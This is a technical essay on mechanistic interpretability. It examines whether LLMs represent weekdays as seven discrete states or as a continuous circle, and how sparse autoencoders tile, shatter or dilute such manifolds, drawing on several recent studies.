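The top row is strong evidence that the two larger models do not respond evenly to movement from one day to the next. The claim that the arcs lie outside the model's normal activations depends more on the other rows, where the differences are modest. The Frobenius norm in Llama 3.1 8B is only 12% higher between the days. In GPT-2 XL, only movement along the curve shows a clear pattern.

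The weekday words in the model's vocabulary amplify the steps but do not fully account for them. The logits of these words change a lot during steering, even when the words are very unlikely to come next. When Gupta and colleagues removed 14 weekday tokens (each name with and without a leading space) from the output and measured the change again, it was much smaller but still had seven peaks. Random sets of 14 tokens also followed this pattern. The tokens that followed it most closely were not weekday words, and their output vectors were no more similar to those of the weekdays than the vectors of random words were.

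Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows exactly what causes the plateaus, or whether low sensitivity reliably identifies normal activations. They also accept that drawing the curve between the centroids differently might give less sensitive arcs.

The steps are also evidence about how the model uses the position, which is a separate question from how the model represents it. An early layer could hold a continuous value that later layers round to the nearest day. At layer 2, the surrounding text has had little chance to change the word's own activation, so seven distinct input words might well give seven distinct states. A different test, using inputs that ought to fall between two days, is needed to find out whether any activations lie on the arcs between them.

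### Clock time

Time of day is the most natural candidate, and the one Engels and colleagues had in mind. Gupta and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", with 22 clock times and all seven days, and recorded the activation at the day's token. If the circle represented time continuously, the 24 hours of a day would spread over about 51 degrees, a seventh of the circle, and times near midnight would lie about 26 degrees from the day's center.

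Early times moved the activation toward the previous day, and late times toward the next, as in the earlier experiment. But the shift was never more than 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days were between 44 and 60 degrees apart. On a continuous circle, 6.3 degrees would correspond to about three hours. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

The model represents the hour mostly outside the plane of the weekday circle, where 99.8% of the variation between hours lay. The first principal component of these activations varied almost entirely with clock time, while the second and third contained the circle.

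The small shift could still matter if the model used it to predict the time, so they tested prompts that end just before an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". They added up the probabilities of 625 ways of writing a time and computed the average predicted hour. Moving the activation halfway to the next or previous day changed this average by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. If the circle were continuous, the change would be around 12 hours. They also moved the activation by the same amount along the direction that separates early from late, after removing that direction's component along the circle. This made the predicted time 1.8 hours earlier when they moved toward "early" and 1.1 hours later when they moved toward "late".

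This is the clearest result in the paper, because the off-circle direction shows that the model's prediction could be moved from that token. It does not show that Mistral 7B, which Engels and colleagues had studied, behaves the same way, because Gupta and colleagues ran this test on Llama.

### Uncertainty between two days

The arcs might instead represent uncertainty. When Wurgaft and colleagues steered along the curve, the model divided its probability between neighboring days, as an uncertain model would. If the arcs do represent uncertainty, a sentence that leaves open whether an event is on Monday or Tuesday should produce an activation between the activations for those two days.

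A circle would be an awkward code for uncertainty between nonadjacent days. The average of the Monday and Wednesday positions points toward Tuesday, at about 62% of the circle's radius. A model that averaged positions would therefore represent "Monday or Wednesday" the same way as a weak Tuesday.

Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." They varied the two days, their order, the rest of the sentence and how strongly the wording favored one day. They recorded the layer 28 activation at the final period. As the wording became more balanced, activations moved toward the center along the spoke of one of the two days rather than around the circle toward the other. When the wording favored neither day, the average distance from the center was 21% to 27% smaller than when the sentence committed to one day, while the angle from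 the nearest spoke hardly changed. When the wording favored the other of the two days, 76% to 95% of the activations were on that day's spoke.

They had to look at individual activations to see this, because averaging a group near Monday with a group near Wednesday would give a point between them even if no single sentence did. The pattern also held in five other sets of sentences, which expressed uncertainty with other adverbs, odds, percentages or "either/or" phrases.

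For neighboring days, however, the two groups were too close together to separate cleanly in those additional sets. The test is therefore least decisive for the arcs between neighboring days, which matter most to the assumption.

Another experiment by Wurgaft and colleagues fits the view that uncertainty lies off the circle. In Llama 3.1 70B, they grouped weekday sums by the number of days to add, from 1–5 up to 16–20, because the model is less certain when the number is larger. Each group formed its own circle with the days still in order, and the circles together made a curved, cylinder-like shape. Steering around a circle changed the day, while steering to a harder group's circle made the answer less certain, so the degree of certainty was a separate dimension from the day.

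### Weekdays in ordinary text

Prompts that researchers write can only test ideas they think of. To look for anything else that might occupy the arcs, Gupta and colleagues took 49,678 excerpts from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. Each excerpt was 16 tokens long and ended in a weekday. They used about a third to find the plane of the circle and projected the other 32,799 onto it.

The arcs between days initially appeared full, because activations for the same day were spread over a typical distance of 0.65 times the circle's radius, compared with 0.90 between neighboring days. The text before the day might cause this spread by rotating the day's position around the circle, as a continuous value would require, or by moving all seven days in the same direction.

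To separate these, they replaced the final day in every excerpt with each of the other six and ran the model on all seven versions. They then subtracted the average of the seven activations from each one, which removes any shift shared by all seven days. The spread fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the radius, and the activations formed seven separate clusters in the right order. The preceding text had mostly shifted the whole circle without rotating it.

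The subtraction is a sound way to look for rotation, because rotation would remain after it. However, the model's later layers receive the original activation, without the subtraction. The experiment does not show how they distinguish a Monday in one context from a shifted Tuesday in another. They could use directions outside the plane or use the context to correct for the shift. The activations at the day's token did contain the day in some form, because a classifier fitted to them identified it with nearly perfect accuracy.

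### Why other ordered concepts need their own tests

The evidence favors seven separate states for weekdays, at least in Llama 3.1 8B, but weekdays are an unusually easy case for this conclusion. English has no word for a day between Monday and Tuesday, and most sentences about a day don't need one. The word statistics that Karkada and colleagues used to explain the circle determine where the seven names go, but they give no meaning to the points between them.

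A temperature can be 20, 20.5 or 20.51 degrees, so text can contain values between any two points. Years come in whole numbers, but a century has a hundred of them, closely spaced along the curve, so almost any point on it is near a year that appears in the training text. A model could represent those years as a hundred small plateaus or one smooth slope, and we can't predict which from the weekday result.

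Color is a useful comparison because hue forms a circle with no gaps. The introduction to Goodfire's series on neural geometry lists circles of weekdays alongside a manifold of hue, saturation and lightness for colors, although one could be continuous and the other not. Gupta and colleagues name color as a case for future work.

Models that process both images and text offer some evidence that continuous inputs can produce continuous representations. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) tested such models on sequences of 11 pictures, each of which gradually changed the color of an object, the height of a rectangle or the angle of a silhouette. The activations moved gradually from one concept to the other, although training on language could have forced them into separate categories. This meets the requirement that inputs occupy the space between two named concepts. The test did not cover whether an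 activation placed there has an intermediate effect, and the paths were straight lines rather than circles.

Wurgaft and colleagues came closer to testing both conditions by training a small network to predict video frames of a car in a valley. The car can be at any position, so the network's activations fill the curve. When they steered along the curve, the predicted frames showed the car moving smoothly uphill. Steering in a straight line gave blurred frames followed by a jump. They also reported smooth changes in a probability for each position, but this is weaker evidence than the frames because they calculated the probability from the activation's distance to known positions, so it was bound to change smoothly along the curve.

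### What seven states would mean for a "Monday" latent

None of these tests of the arcs involved an SAE, but their results affect how much information a latent for "Monday" could leave out. If the circle is continuous, that latent would cover a range of positions around Monday. Someone who saw only that it was active would not know whether the position was closer to Sunday or to Tuesday, and the model might be using that difference. If the model has only seven states, one latent per day can identify the state completely.

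The spokes also suit a latent, which has one direction and one strength. As a sentence made Monday less certain, the activation moved toward the center along Monday's spoke. A latent aligned with that spoke could represent this change by firing more weakly, but it could not represent which other day was possible.

"Monday" is therefore a better candidate for a unit-level concept than it appears from the circular plot. The latent still has to be specific and sensitive, which could be difficult because of the shifts in ordinary text. If the encoder reads only along Monday's direction in the plane of the circle, it will receive a signal whose strength varies with the preceding text, and it could miss some Mondays or fire on other days. A trained SAE might avoid this by reading other directions, but that has to be measured on its latents.

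Even with seven states, the order of the days is found only in the angles between the latents' decoder directions. If the circle is continuous, a latent that points halfway between Monday and Tuesday could represent a real value of the concept. But if there are seven states, it is more likely to respond to something the two days share, or to result from how the SAE divides the plane.

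## Why a sparsity penalty covers a circle with many latents

Suppose the circle is continuous, so an activation can lie at any angle. Two coordinates are then enough to describe every position on it, but an SAE can lower its training loss by using dozens of latents for the same circle.

### One circle, worked in full

Take activations that are equally likely to lie anywhere on a circle of radius 1. An SAE has $n$ latents for this circle, with decoder directions of length 1 at equal angles. Other concepts use up most of the SAE's budget, so only one of these latents can fire at a time. The best choice is the latent nearest to the activation. If the angle between them is $\varphi$, the latent should fire at $\cos\varphi$, which leaves a squared error of $\sin^2\varphi$. The angle ranges from $-\pi/n$ to $\pi/n$, so the mean squared error is

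$$E(n)=\frac{n}{2\pi}\int_{-\pi/n}^{\pi/n}\sin^2\varphi\,d\varphi=\frac12\left(1-\frac{\sin(2\pi/n)}{2\pi/n}\right)$$

The error is about 0.18 for 4 latents, 0.065 for 7 and 0.006 for 24. Each added latent reduces it, but by less than the one before. For large $n$ the error is close to $\pi^2/(3n^2)$, so doubling the number of latents cuts it to about a quarter.

The active latent gives only a rough position. Like a single motor cell, it responds equally to points the same distance on either side of its preferred direction, and the reconstruction always points along the latent's own direction.

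Now let two latents fire at once. Three latents, 120 degrees apart, can then reconstruct every point exactly. Two latents in total would not be enough, because activations can't be negative and two directions can only add up to points in the wedge between them. If neighboring latents are an angle $\delta$ apart and the point lies at an angle $\theta$ from the first, their activations are

$$z_1=\frac{\sin(\delta-\theta)}{\sin\delta}\qquad\quad z_2=\frac{\sin\theta}{\sin\delta}$$

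With three latents, the ratio of the two active latents' activations gives the angle, and if the concept is weaker, both activations shrink by the same factor. This is a population code in the strict sense. One latent is enough only for the three points that lie on a decoder direction. A fourth latent could not improve the reconstruction, so a limit on the *number* of active latents favors tiling the circle with more latents only when it allows the circle fewer than two active latents.

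If the activations take only seven values, as the evidence suggests for weekdays in Llama 3.1 8B, one latent per value is enough.

### What the L1 penalty rewards

An L1 penalty adds up the activations and ignores how many latents produce them. For a point between two neighbors, the total is

$$z_1+z_2=\frac{\cos(\theta-\delta/2)}{\cos(\delta/2)}$$

It equals 1 when the point lies on either decoder direction and is highest halfway between them, at $1/\cos(\delta/2)$. Moving the neighbors closer together lowers the total everywhere in between:

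| Latents on the circle | Angle between neighbors | Mean squared error with one active | Mean L1 cost of exact reconstruction | L1 cost halfway between neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 120° | 0.293 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 90° | 0.182 | 1.27 | 1.41 |
| 7 | 51° | 0.065 | 1.07 | 1.11 |
| 24 | 15° | 0.006 | 1.006 | 1.009 |

The L1 penalty for an exact reconstruction is at least 1, because activations on vectors of length 1 must sum to at least 1 to reach a point at distance 1 from the origin. Going from 3 latents to 24 therefore removes nearly all of the penalty above this minimum, even though 3 latents already reconstruct the circle perfectly and two latents still fire at most points. An L1 penalty thus favors tiling even when the SAE could use two latents at each point on the circle.

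Trained SAEs behave this way on a circle. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a circle. The SAEs divided the circle into shorter arcs as the number of latents rose from 4 to 8 to 24. Each increase lowered the total loss slightly, and it could take dozens of latents before the loss leveled off.

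### How many directions one concept can take up

The two incentives also apply in higher dimensions. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, consider a concept whose values span $q$ dimensions and lie at distance $t$ from the center. At most $k$ latents may fire for it, and the reconstruction must come within $\varepsilon$ of every value. If $k$ is smaller than $q$, the number of decoder directions $N$ must satisfy

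$$N\;\geq\;C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(q-k)/k}$$

where $C$ does not depend on $\varepsilon$. The proof compares areas. Any $k$ directions span a flat subspace, and the values within $\varepsilon$ of it form a thin band on the sphere of possible values. The band's share of the sphere is proportional to at most $(\varepsilon/t)^{q-k}$. A dictionary with $N$ directions offers at most about $N^k$ such bands, and together they have to cover the concept.

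For a circle with one active latent, the exponent is 1, so halving the largest error takes twice as many latents. For a seven-dimensional concept, it takes 64 times as many with one active latent and about 2.5 times as many with three. If seven latents can be active together and activations can be negative, seven directions are enough for a perfect reconstruction. Activations in an ordinary SAE can't be negative, so it needs at least eight directions, just as it needs three for a circle.

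The bound requires the concept to fill a patch of the sphere, so it does not apply to seven separate days. It also does not apply to a loop that bends through extra dimensions, like those Modell and colleagues plotted for days and months, because a curve is too thin to fill a patch. If one latent fires at a time, the number of latents needed to tile a curve grows only in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, however many dimensions the curve bends through. The steep growth therefore applies to concepts that vary in many independent ways, which weekdays do not.

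For their second result, on the L1 penalty, Dalili and Mahdavi start from a dictionary whose $q$ perpendicular directions already span the concept and ask whether adding another direction in the same subspace lowers the loss. On a unit circle, suppose there are latents at 0 and 90 degrees, an activation at 45 degrees, and a loss of half the squared error plus 0.1 times the sum of the latent activations. With these two latents, the lowest possible loss is 0.131, reached when each fires at 0.607. Adding a latent at 45 degrees that fires alone at 0.9 lowers the loss to 0.095.

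Dalili and Mahdavi prove that any additional direction in the subspace lowers the average loss if the penalty is not too strong and the concept's values are spread evenly over the whole sphere. Spare latents that duplicate existing ones are also unstable, because rotating a duplicate by an arbitrarily small angle lowers the loss. This matters because SAEs usually have many more latents than dimensions. However, the proof uses the best possible activations for each input, which a trained encoder can only approximate. It also covers only L1, and they acknowledge that it does not show that TopK training must end in a fragmented dictionary.

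They tested TopK on synthetic data instead. Each input combined four of 256 concepts, which had between 1 and 16 dimensions, and the SAEs had 4,096 latents. For each concept, they counted the latents that supplied 90% of its reconstruction, measured by squared length:

| L0 | 1 dimension | 4 dimensions | 8 dimensions | 12 dimensions | 16 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2.0 | 8.1 | 17.9 | 25.9 | 31.8 |
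| 32 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 15.0 | 22.7 | 646.8 |

The SAEs nearly always used about two latents per dimension, presumably one for each end of an axis. Halving L0 fragmented only the 16-dimensional concepts, and the explained share of their variance fell from 93% to 47%. A shortage of active latents can therefore cause extreme splitting, but in this test it affected the largest concepts first. A circle needs only two active latents, so we should expect it to be among the last concepts that a TopK SAE splits for this reason.

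### Compact capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an SAE can encode a manifold. Let $q$ again be the number of dimensions of the flat subspace that contains the manifold, so that $q=2$ for a circle. In compact capture, one fixed group $S$ of at most $q$ latents reconstructs the whole manifold:

$$\Big\lVert x-\sum_{i\in S}z_i(x)\,d_i\Big\rVert\leq\varepsilon\quad\text{for every point } x \text{ on the manifold}$$

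Here $z_i(x)$ is the activation of latent $i$ and $d_i$ is its decoder direction. The same latents reconstruct every point, and only the proportions between their activations change.

Shattering and dilution are forms of tiling, which uses far more than $q$ latents. In shattering, different parts of the manifold activate nearly disjoint sets of latents, so moving along it switches one latent off and the next one on. In dilution, several latents fire at each point and the sets for neighboring points overlap heavily, but no group of $q$ latents accounts for the whole manifold. The total number of latents is often about ten times $q$, because several latents cover each region.

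To tell the three apart from activations alone, Bhalla and colleagues record only whether each latent is on ($s_i=1$) or off ($s_i=-1$). They then fit an Ising model, which physicists devised to describe magnets:

$$p(s)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}\,s_i s_j+\sum_i h_i\,s_i\Big)$$

$h_i$ reflects how readily latent $i$ fires in general. Once all the other latents are accounted for, the coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if latents $i$ and $j$ tend to fire together and negative if one tends to exclude the other. Counts of how often two latents fire together would also be high for latents that fire on nearly every input and for pairs linked only through a third latent.

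Compact capture appears as a small group with mostly positive couplings, shattering appears as a large group with mostly negative couplings, and dilution appears as a large group with a mixture of both. Bhalla and colleagues summarize each group by the average sign of its couplings, which lies between −1 and 1.

By these definitions, 24 latents that each fire on a different part of a circle shatter it. Seven latents that each fire for one day of the week also shatter their circle, although that code is ideal if the model has only seven states. "Shattering" therefore describes how the latents fire and does not by itself show that the SAE has lost anything.

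The three-latent code fits none of the definitions exactly. It has one more latent than compact capture allows, and a different pair fires in each third of the circle. No SAE with non-negative activations can meet the strict definition for a circle centered on zero, unless a constant offset moves the whole circle into the wedge between two decoder directions. The SAE would then also add that offset to inputs without the concept. In practice, "compact" has to allow a few more latents than $q$.

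### When a small group is guaranteed

A theorem by Bhalla and colleagues gives conditions under which compact capture is possible. The manifold must lie in a flat subspace of $q$ dimensions, and exactly $q$ decoder directions must span that subspace. The SAE must also reconstruct the manifold with an error of at most some small $\eta$. The last condition concerns how similar the decoder directions are:

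$$\max_{i\neq j}\,|d_i\cdot d_j|\;\leq\;\mu\;<\;\frac{1}{2q-1}$$

The $q$ latents then reconstruct the whole manifold with an error of at most a constant times $\eta$. The result uses older work in sparse coding, which showed that if a dictionary's directions are this dissimilar, a sufficiently sparse method can find the right group and will assign little weight to the other directions.

For a circle, the similarity between any two decoder directions has to stay below 1/3, so the lines along them must be more than 70.5 degrees apart. Three directions in one plane can't meet this condition, because at least two of their lines are within 60 degrees of each other. Non-negative latents need at least three directions to cover a centered circle, so the theorem doesn't describe ordinary SAEs here. It instead applies to an idealized method that keeps the SAE's dictionary but replaces its encoder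 with orthogonal matching pursuit, which selects directions one at a time and can give them negative weights.

Trained dictionaries don't meet the similarity condition either, since Engels and colleagues found clusters in Mistral 7B linked by similarities of at least 0.5. The theorem shows that sparse coding is compatible with compact capture given a suitable dictionary, but not that training finds one. Under an L1 penalty, the additional directions that lower the loss break the similarity condition.

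### Forty-eight manifolds at nine levels of sparsity

Bhalla and colleagues then tested how the regime depends on sparsity, using synthetic data in which they knew every manifold. They made six versions each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. Each of these 48 manifolds had its own randomly oriented subspace in a 128-dimensional space. They rescaled the manifolds to the same average size, which made the six circles identical apart from their orientation. Every input was the sum of points from four randomly chosen manifolds, with almost no noise.

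They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on two million of these inputs, using nine values of K from 3 to 25. For each manifold, they selected the latents whose decoder directions explained the most variance, kept only those latents' activations, and measured the fraction of the manifold's variance that the SAE still reconstructed. If an SAE captures a manifold compactly, this fraction should be near 1 with about $q$ latents. They also counted the latents that fired on at least a tenth of a manifold's points, and measured how widely the points that activated each latent were spread over the manifold.

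The score was highest near K = 4 and lower on both sides. At low K, several manifolds shared the same latents, and each manifold was split across unrelated groups of latents. At intermediate K, a compact group covered each manifold. At high K, many redundant latents fired at every point, and individual latents became less specific. Bhalla and colleagues identify these stages with shattering, capture and dilution.

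The sequence is plausible, but its boundaries are uncertain. Only one SAE had a K below 4, so the evidence for a decline below that value is weak. K = 4 also allows only one active latent per manifold on average, while the shapes need one to four dimensions, about 2.6 on average. Reconstructing four of them exactly would take 10 or 11 active latents. The couplings formed their clearest groups at a K of about 8 to 16, which fits this count better than K = 4 does.

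The low-K result also differs from shattering, which is defined as each latent covering its own piece of a manifold. Latents shared by several manifolds look more like the mixtures that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found when L0 was too low.

The high-K result complicates the advice to raise L0. A higher L0 can undo absorption and mixing for on-off concepts. But if K is larger than a manifold requires, a TopK SAE can use the extra latents without penalty, because TopK only limits how many are active. The right L0 therefore depends on how many dimensions all the active concepts span together, which varies from one input to the next.

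Even after dilution, it was still possible to tell which latents belong together. Bhalla and colleagues grouped latents by the strength of their couplings, regardless of sign, and the groups reproduced the shape of every type of manifold, even for SAEs outside the capture regime.

### When tiling crowds out rarer concepts

Latents that an SAE uses to cover a circle are not available for other concepts. In the L1 example, going from 4 latents to 24 lowers the average sum of activations by 0.27. If the penalty is 0.1 per unit of activation, this reduces the loss by 0.027 each time the concept occurs, or about 0.0013 for each of the 20 extra latents. A latent for a missing on-off concept of strength 1 would reduce the loss by about 0.9 per occurrence, because it would replace an error of 1 with a penalty of 0.1. Using the extra latents on the circle therefore reduces the loss more only if the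 circle's concept occurs more than about 670 times as often as the missing one. The most common concepts in a language model could well occur that much more often than the rarest.

Michaud and colleagues turn this trade-off into a model of how SAEs change with size. They adapted it from a 2024 theory by Ari Brill about how neural networks divide their capacity. Let $p_i$ be the frequency of concept $i$ and $L_i(n_i)$ the loss it causes when it has $n_i$ latents. An SAE with $N$ latents minimizes

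$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\sum_i n_i=N$$

The frequencies fall with rank as $p_i\propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. If every concept is either present or absent, one latent is all it can use, and the SAE simply learns the $N$ most common concepts. For manifolds, Michaud and colleagues assume instead that the loss falls gradually as $L_i(n)=n^{-\beta}$. The best number of latents for concept $i$ is then proportional to $p_i^{1/(1+\beta)}$, and the number of concepts $D(N)$ that receive any latents grows as

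$$D(N)\propto N\ \text{ if }\alpha<\beta,\qquad\qquad D(N)\propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}\ \text{ if }\beta<\alpha$$

When $\alpha<\beta$, the benefit of more tiling falls faster than concept frequencies do, so a larger SAE keeps discovering new concepts at a steady rate. When $\beta<\alpha$, common manifolds take up a growing share of the latents as the SAE grows. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.05$, for example, an SAE ten times as large would discover only about five times as many concepts.

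A single manifold can cause this. In one simulation, the most common concept was a manifold with a $\beta$ far below $\alpha$, and all the others were on-off concepts. An SAE with 100 million latents learned only 3 million concepts and used nearly all its remaining latents for the manifold. The model assumes that each latent serves one concept and that different concepts occupy perpendicular subspaces. Michaud and colleagues accept that neither assumption holds exactly and that absorption violates the first.

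The circle in the worked example is a harmless case. Both its error with one active latent and its avoidable L1 penalty shrink as $1/n^2$, which corresponds to a $\beta$ of 2 for the part of the loss that extra latents can remove. Hollow spheres with many dimensions are a greater risk. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on them, the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents, with a measured $\beta$ of roughly 0.05 for spheres with six to eight dimensions. That figure may exaggerate the problem, because the total loss includes a penalty that extra latents can't remove, which makes its curve look flatter than the curve for the avoidable part alone.

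### Whether real SAEs are in that regime

Michaud and colleagues leave this question open because they don't know how often a language model's concepts occur or what shapes its manifolds have. They base one estimate on two public SAEs for Gemma 2, in which a latent's firing frequency fell as its rank to the power of −0.74 and −0.57. They infer that $\alpha$ is about 0.5 to 0.7 if latents match concepts one to one. But the power in their own formula is $-(1+\alpha)$, so these measurements would make $\alpha$ negative, which is outside the range their model covers. The measurements would also suggest a flatter distribution of frequencies, under which an SAE benefits less from favoring common concepts. A second estimate, which they call highly speculative, derives $\alpha$ from the rate at which language models improve with size and gives values between 0.07 and 0.34.

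Their best argument against crowding out is that real concepts vary in strength, as the cone-shaped plots by Engels and colleagues had shown in language models. When they trained ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs on points at distances from 0.5 to 2 from the center, instead of all at distance 1, the loss stopped improving after about two latents per dimension, or four for a circle.

Tiling should still reduce the L1 penalty in this case, because both activations grow with the radius. The obstacle is probably the encoder, because a ReLU latent's boundary is flat. If the boundary lies 0.9 from the center, the latent covers an arc of 26 degrees on either side of its direction at radius 1, but 63 degrees at radius 2 and nothing at radius 0.5. The SAE therefore can't give such a latent a narrow tile that works at every radius. TopK compares latents with one another, and their ranking can be the same at any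 radius, so this obstacle may not prevent tiling in TopK SAEs. Michaud and colleagues did not test them on these shapes.

They also looked directly for tiling in trained SAEs. If latents are packed tightly along a curve, each one's decoder direction should be almost identical to its nearest neighbor's. Few latents in SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B had such a close neighbor. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbor, but in the one they examined closely, that neighbor never fired in over 250 million tokens. Many of the latents that did fire responded to single digits or letters. SAEs on an image model, Inception-v1, had more near-identical pairs, but these could be duplicates rather than tiling.

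The check rules out only very fine tiling. On a flat circle, it takes at least 26 evenly spaced latents for neighbors to reach a similarity of 0.97. Neighbors would have a similarity of 0.87 with twelve latents and 0.62 with seven, so an SAE could divide every calendar circle in the model by month or by day of the week without producing any of the near-identical pairs that Michaud and colleagues looked for.

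## What trained SAEs do with years, weekdays and other ordered concepts

Michaud and colleagues looked for tiling without knowing where a model's circles were. A more direct method is to start from a known concept, run the SAE on each of its values and record which latents fire. Researchers did this for calendar words in GPT-2, using SAEs with between 768 and 98,304 latents.

The smallest SAE had a single weekday latent, which fired strongly on all seven days. The largest had ten weekday latents, of which three fired on every day and the other seven each fired on only one day. Months followed the same pattern, with one general latent in the smallest SAE and many specific ones in the larger SAEs. Most year latents, by contrast, fired on a range of years or on a pattern such as the start and end of each decade, and only the largest SAEs had more than a few latents for single years.

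A small SAE can therefore have a latent for "day of the week" and none for "Monday", while a large one has candidates for both. However, the researchers counted a latent as specific to a day if that day triggered the peak activation in each of its 20 strongest examples. This test checks specificity only where the latent fires most strongly, and it doesn't check sensitivity, which is how reliably the latent fires when the day is mentioned.

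The decoder directions contained more information about dates than any single latent did. When the researchers plotted the directions of the year latents on two principal components, the years lay in order around a curve. Latents unrelated to calendar years also fell roughly into historical order by their angle in this plot. A latent for Saddam Hussein came before those for Barack Obama and Mitt Romney, which came before one for Donald Trump. The order had errors, such as similar positions for the "medieval" and "fascism" latents. No latent in the SAE pointed along the timeline.

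### How many latents reconstruct a concept in Llama 3.1 8B

Bhalla and colleagues measured how widely an SAE spreads a concept over its latents. They trained L1, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 million tokens of text. The SAEs had 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and all but the L1 SAEs had an L0 of 64, 128 or 256. The main analysis covered only the 16 of 25 SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance in the activations.

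They then wrote or collected texts in which one concept varied, and recorded the activation at the last token. Six of their nine concepts came from short templates:

| Concept | Number of prompts | Template | Shape of the activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 420 | It's (time) on (day) | circle |
| Year | 199 | The date is (year) | helix |
| Temperature | 150 | Today it's (number) degrees Fahrenheit outside | line |
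| Age | 99 | They are (number) years old. | line |
| Color | about 900 | The hex code (code) is for the color | paraboloid |
| Geographical location | about 4,000 | The geographical coordinates (latitude, longitude) are in the country of | hierarchical tree |

The others were formality, sentence length and political bias.

For each concept, they repeated the test from their synthetic experiment, choosing latents one at a time by how much of the remaining variance their decoder directions explained. The score is a restricted $R^2$:

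$$R^2(n)=1-\frac{\sum_x\lVert m(x)-\hat m_n(x)\rVert^2}{\sum_x\lVert m(x)-\bar m\rVert^2}$$

Here $m(x)$ is the concept's part of the activation for prompt $x$, $\hat m_n(x)$ is its reconstruction from $n$ latents, and $\bar m$ is the average of $m(x)$ over all prompts. Under compact capture, the score should level off once $n$ reaches the number of dimensions the concept spans.

The score, averaged over concepts and SAE types, kept rising well past that number before it leveled off. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that these SAEs are in the dilution regime, in which many partly redundant latents share a concept.

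The result rules out compact capture as the typical case, but it is weaker evidence for dilution in particular. In the idealized week from earlier, with seven evenly spaced days and one latent for each, any $n$ latents reconstruct $n$ days perfectly and the other days not at all, so $R^2$ is $n/7$. It is 0.29 with two latents and reaches 1 only with all seven, even though the circle has two dimensions and no latent is redundant. An average over nine concepts also can't show whether the SAEs divided weekdays cleanly and geography messily.

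The exact $m(x)$ is known only in synthetic data. In Llama, anything else that changes between prompts may be counted as part of the concept. The weekday prompts also vary the hour, which Gupta and colleagues found to lie mostly outside the plane of the weekday circle, so some of the additional latents could be needed to represent the hour.

Dalili and Mahdavi selected 77 latents from a public SAE for layer 8 of Mistral 7B because they responded to month names. The 12 that contributed most to the representation of the months supplied only 28% of the total activation of the 77. One latent per month would therefore leave out most of the SAE's response to these words, though some of that response may be to other properties, such as the capital letter.

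### Years by digit and decade, weekdays by region

Bhalla and colleagues plotted tuning curves for each SAE's top ten latents, showing how strongly each latent activated for each year in the prompt. The curves were smooth, and their ranges overlapped. Most SAEs had latents for the last digit, which fired every ten years, and latents that carried information about the decade.

In an idealized version of this code, "1987" activates one latent for years ending in 7 and another for the 1980s, and only together do they identify the year. Ten digit latents and 20 decade latents could cover two centuries, which would take 200 latents if each year had its own. This is a population code because the value comes from the joint activity of several units. In the motor cortex's population code, the direction of movement depends on how strongly each cell fires relative to the others, while this code would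 depend only on which latents are on. Each latent could still be a unit-level concept with a simple label.

The digit latents may respond to digit tokens in any number, not specifically in years. Llama 3.1 splits long numbers into groups of at most three digits, so "1987" becomes "198" and "7", and the recorded activation belongs to the "7". A latent that fires on the token "7" in any number would produce the same curve. Testing the latents on prices or page numbers would show whether they are specific to years.

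For weekdays, Bhalla and colleagues mapped which latent was most active at each point in the space. The regions of the map matched single days in every type of SAE, though TopK SAEs separated the days by angle and L1 SAEs with flat boundaries. Such a map always divides the space into regions, even if a dozen other latents fire at every point, so it can't show whether an SAE has seven clean day latents or a diluted code. The match does suggest that the strongest latent is often enough to identify the day, which is all there is to recover if the model has only seven weekday states.

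### Ten latents that count characters

The clearest example of a joint code is one for the number of characters since the last line break. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. The model has to keep track of the character count itself, because its input tokens don't include one.

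They found ten latents whose activations rose and fell smoothly with the character count. For most counts, two of the ten were active, and the latents for higher counts covered wider ranges. In one prompt, a latent for roughly 35 to 55 characters was active together with one for roughly 45 to 65. The ten came from a dictionary of 10 million latents, which the researchers had trained as a crosscoder. A crosscoder is a relative of the SAE that works across several layers.

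The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. Reconstructions from the ten latents followed this curve closely, with slight bends near the decoder directions. The ten latents could cover 150 counts because neighboring latents fired together, and their relative strengths changed gradually from one count to the next. Those relative strengths encode the count, so this is a population code in the strict sense.

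A good linear prediction does not show that a concept is one-dimensional, because a single direction can order points well even when they lie on a curve. Here, a linear probe predicted the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, although the model does not store the count along one direction.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the curve. They replaced the average activation for the true count with the average for another count, changing only the six dimensions. This changed whether the model predicted a line break. Removing those dimensions had a large effect on the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break.

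They also explained how later computation uses the curve. Line width has a similar curve. Certain attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens) rotate one curve relative to the other, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. The match is then strongest when the line is almost full. Several heads use different offsets, and their combined output gives a more precise estimate of the space remaining. Feucht and colleagues looked for this kind of geometric computation in calendar sums and did not find it.

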